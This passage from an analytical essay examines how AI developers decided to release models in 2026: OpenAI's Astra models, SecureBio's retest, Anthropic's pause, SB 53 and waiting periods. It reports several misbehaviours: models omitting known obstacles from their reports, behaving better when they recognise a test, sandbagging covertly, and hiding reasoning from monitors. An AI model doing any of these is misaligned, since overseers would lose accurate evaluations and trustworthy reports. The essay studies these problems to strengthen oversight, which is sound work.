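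Leaving out known obstacles is a form of deception, and deception was one of the reasons OpenAI had just cancelled GPT-6.1. The two decisions may still be consistent, since GPT-6.1 may have deceived users often and seriously, while GPT-6.2 may have been only slightly worse than a model already in use. But readers cannot tell from the findings that Mowshowitz relays, which give the direction of the change but not its size or a limit. If OpenAI had published a rule that a model may omit a known obstacle in at most 2% of reports, with an upper bound below that figure, readers could have checked both decisions against it.

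### SecureBio's test and retest

SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra and tested several variants with different safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). In one variant, OpenAI had switched off the separate filters that look for biological misuse, leaving only the model's own training to make it refuse. This variant refused 2.1% of one set of hazardous requests. Earlier models had refused all of them under the same conditions.

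| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives access |
| 30 October | It reports its preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |

The repaired variant refused every request in the set. The variants with all production safeguards had already been refusing them, so a test of the complete system would have missed the fault. SecureBio argues that the model's own refusals still matter because someone might get around the filters or OpenAI might switch them off for trusted users. If a developer relies on two layers of protection, it needs a criterion for each layer as well as one for the complete system.

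This is the best evidence from 2026 that outside testing can change a model before release. The retest is weaker evidence that the fault is gone, because SecureBio's 100% figure comes from the same benchmark that exposed it. A repair can fit the test cases without removing the fault, as the letter sorter's extra rules fitted the ten letters it had got wrong. Refusals on a new set of requests would be more convincing. SecureBio could only report its findings, and OpenAI decided how to respond.

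### Anthropic's pause

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several measures in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that these include a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The pause will last until Anthropic has better internal systems for flagging harm, according to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026).

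Anthropic acted much earlier in a model's development when it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

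Delaying training covers a risk that a pause in release leaves open. A company can use an unreleased model for its own research for months, and a misbehaving model could do damage there. But neither measure came with a numerical threshold for ending it. Amodei said the delay could continue if Anthropic was "not satisfied" with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The people who will judge that progress also have a commercial reason to end the delay.

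### How far these decisions were gates

A release gate needs a limit that the developer sets before testing and a rule for handling uncertainty. Outsiders can check the decision only if the limit is public.

| Decision | Public limit | Fixed beforehand | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating GPT-6 Astra Critical | Yes, in words | Yes, in the 2025 framework | OpenAI added protections while the rating was still in doubt |
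| Releasing GPT-6 Astra | Only "sufficiently minimize" | The wording, but no known figure | Confidence intervals for some jailbreak tests |
| Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra | An unspecified "bar" | Unknown | None in the public explanation |
| Pausing Anthropic's releases | Better systems for flagging harm, with no figure | No, announced with the pause | None in the announcement as reported |

Of the decisions in the table, the rating came closest to a gate, but it was the only one that did not determine whether a model would be released. The others were judgements, although OpenAI may have used numerical limits internally. A judgement can still be right, and both companies did hold models back. But nobody outside the companies can tell whether they would have made the same decisions with a competitor about to launch.

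Developers have some good reasons to keep a limit private. For example, a published limit on one type of attack could show attackers where protection is weak. Instead of publishing the limit, a developer could write it down before testing and give the file's hash to an outside body. After the decision, the developer could show the file to a regulator and use the hash to prove that the limit had not changed.

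Registration would also settle which version of a figure counts. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it changed the model's published hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2%, according to Fortune (2026). It also changed the previous model's rate from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said the changes were fixes to give the best estimate of the available model's performance, which is plausible. But if the limit for release had been 3%, GPT-6 Astra would have failed on the first figure and passed on the second.

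### Models that recognise tests

The letter sorter cannot tell a test letter from a real one. A frontier model sometimes can, and it may behave better when it does. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those. Then

measured failure rate = (1 − r) × true failure rate.

If a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in them, testers will measure a rate of 0.5%. This is a tenth of the real rate, so the upper confidence bound has to be multiplied by ten. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the real rate is about 0.1% if the model recognised none of the tests, 1% if it recognised 90%, and 10% if it recognised 99%. If it recognised all of them, no number of tests would be enough to bound the real rate.

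Nobody knows r with any precision. Testers can look for passages in the chain of thought where a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, but a model can recognise a test without writing anything down. On 9 September OpenAI revised its system card to stress that its measurements cover only what the model puts into words, and added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The warning is correct and applies directly to the traps in which Astra never misbehaved. It would have been more useful in the first version of the card, which came out with the model.

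A related problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. This could make a dangerous model appear to be below a capability threshold. If Astra tried to sandbag covertly, OpenAI "would likely be unable to catch it", according to the system card, as quoted in the newsletter Transformer. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and concludes from the similar alignment scores of GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 that OpenAI is losing ground. This conclusion is speculative because the two models may simply behave similarly, but the scores alone cannot rule it out.

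Testing models on real work can help because it gives them fewer clues that they are in a test. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But a monitor raises these flags, and Astra is better than Sol at hiding its reasoning from monitors, so the lower count could partly reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

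### Outside reviews of a developer's verdict

In October METR, an outside organisation, published a review of the part of Anthropic's risk report that concludes the risk of catastrophic harm from misbehaviour by its models is low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

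The point estimate is within the limit, but the upper bound is above it. Under the hospital's rule, the result would be inconclusive and the system would stay out of use. If the developer's models are already widely used, the practical question is whether to release more capable ones.

METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to safeguards or to training in good behaviour, so its judgement does not carry over to a more capable model. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

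### Company discretion and outside oversight

The best argument for leaving these decisions to developers is that they know their models and can act on evidence that no test measures. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem with the GPT-4o update before any test checked it for flattery. Developers can also act faster than a legislature, and a threshold written into law in 2025 could have been useless by the end of 2026. Amodei adds that good practice spreads because companies competing for staff copy what attracts recruits to a rival.

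The events of 2026 give this argument some support. OpenAI cancelled a model, and Anthropic paused its releases without an incident forcing it to. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, but one day's share price is weak evidence that caution benefits a company. The record is also one-sided, because companies announce the models they hold back but have no reason to disclose which released models they should have held back.

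Barez welcomed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 but argued that such decisions should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis, also reacting to the cancellation, wanted governments to lead in setting clear rules. The hospital avoids a conflict of interest by giving the decision to a panel with no stake in the project. A frontier developer's leaders cannot have that independence because they answer for the company's revenue.

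California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came into force in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and decide whether their safeguards are adequate. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

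SB 53 makes a developer's own promises legally binding, which is useful when the promises are precise. The state sets no limit of its own and does not approve releases. A developer that promises an upper bound below 1% can break the law by missing it, but a violation is hard to prove if the developer promised only to "sufficiently minimize" risk. The law may therefore discourage the numerical limits that would make it effective. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company like Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it went public in November.

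Amodei wants federal law to go further. Ortutay reported that he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the access of an employee, which Anthropic has begun to allow. These proposals would suit Anthropic commercially, because it would lose less business by pausing if its rivals were bound by the same rules. The details therefore need close examination, but an evaluator with such access could see evidence that a company leaves out of its public reports.

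Outside evaluators can lose their independence too. Barez warned that companies could capture the process for their own benefit, which is easiest if the developer chooses and pays the evaluator. A law could reduce this risk by having the regulator assign evaluators. It would also need to let those evaluators stop a release when a model fails to meet a limit.

### Fixed waiting periods

A developer could also wait a set time before using or releasing a model, whatever the test results. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI now restricts internal use of Astra models for a period before its staff can use them widely as coding agents.

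A waiting period has advantages over a threshold. It doesn't require agreement on a measure, a developer can't tune a model to pass it, and anyone can check whether 14 days have passed. It also gives outside testers time, though 14 days may not be enough. SecureBio received the repaired version of GPT-6.2 on the eleventh day after it got access, and delivered its final report on the eighteenth.

A waiting period reveals how a model behaves only if people use the model during it, and more use reveals more. Suppose a model takes a harmful action once in 10,000 tasks. If staff give it 5,000 tasks a day, they can expect to see about seven such actions in 14 days. If they give it 200 a day, there is a 76% chance that they will see none in that time.

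Waiting periods are the same length for harmless and dangerous models, and people may come to treat the last day as a release date. Staged public releases can be even shorter. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and was due to reach paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

A better rule would combine a minimum wait, a minimum amount of monitored use and a limit on the rate of harmful actions. For example, a developer could keep a new model in restricted use for at least 14 days and 70,000 tasks, and release it only if the upper bound on that rate was below 1 in 10,000. Over 70,000 tasks, this would allow at most two detected harmful actions. The developer would also have to measure how many harmful actions its monitors miss, because if they caught only half, the true rate could be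 twice the bound.
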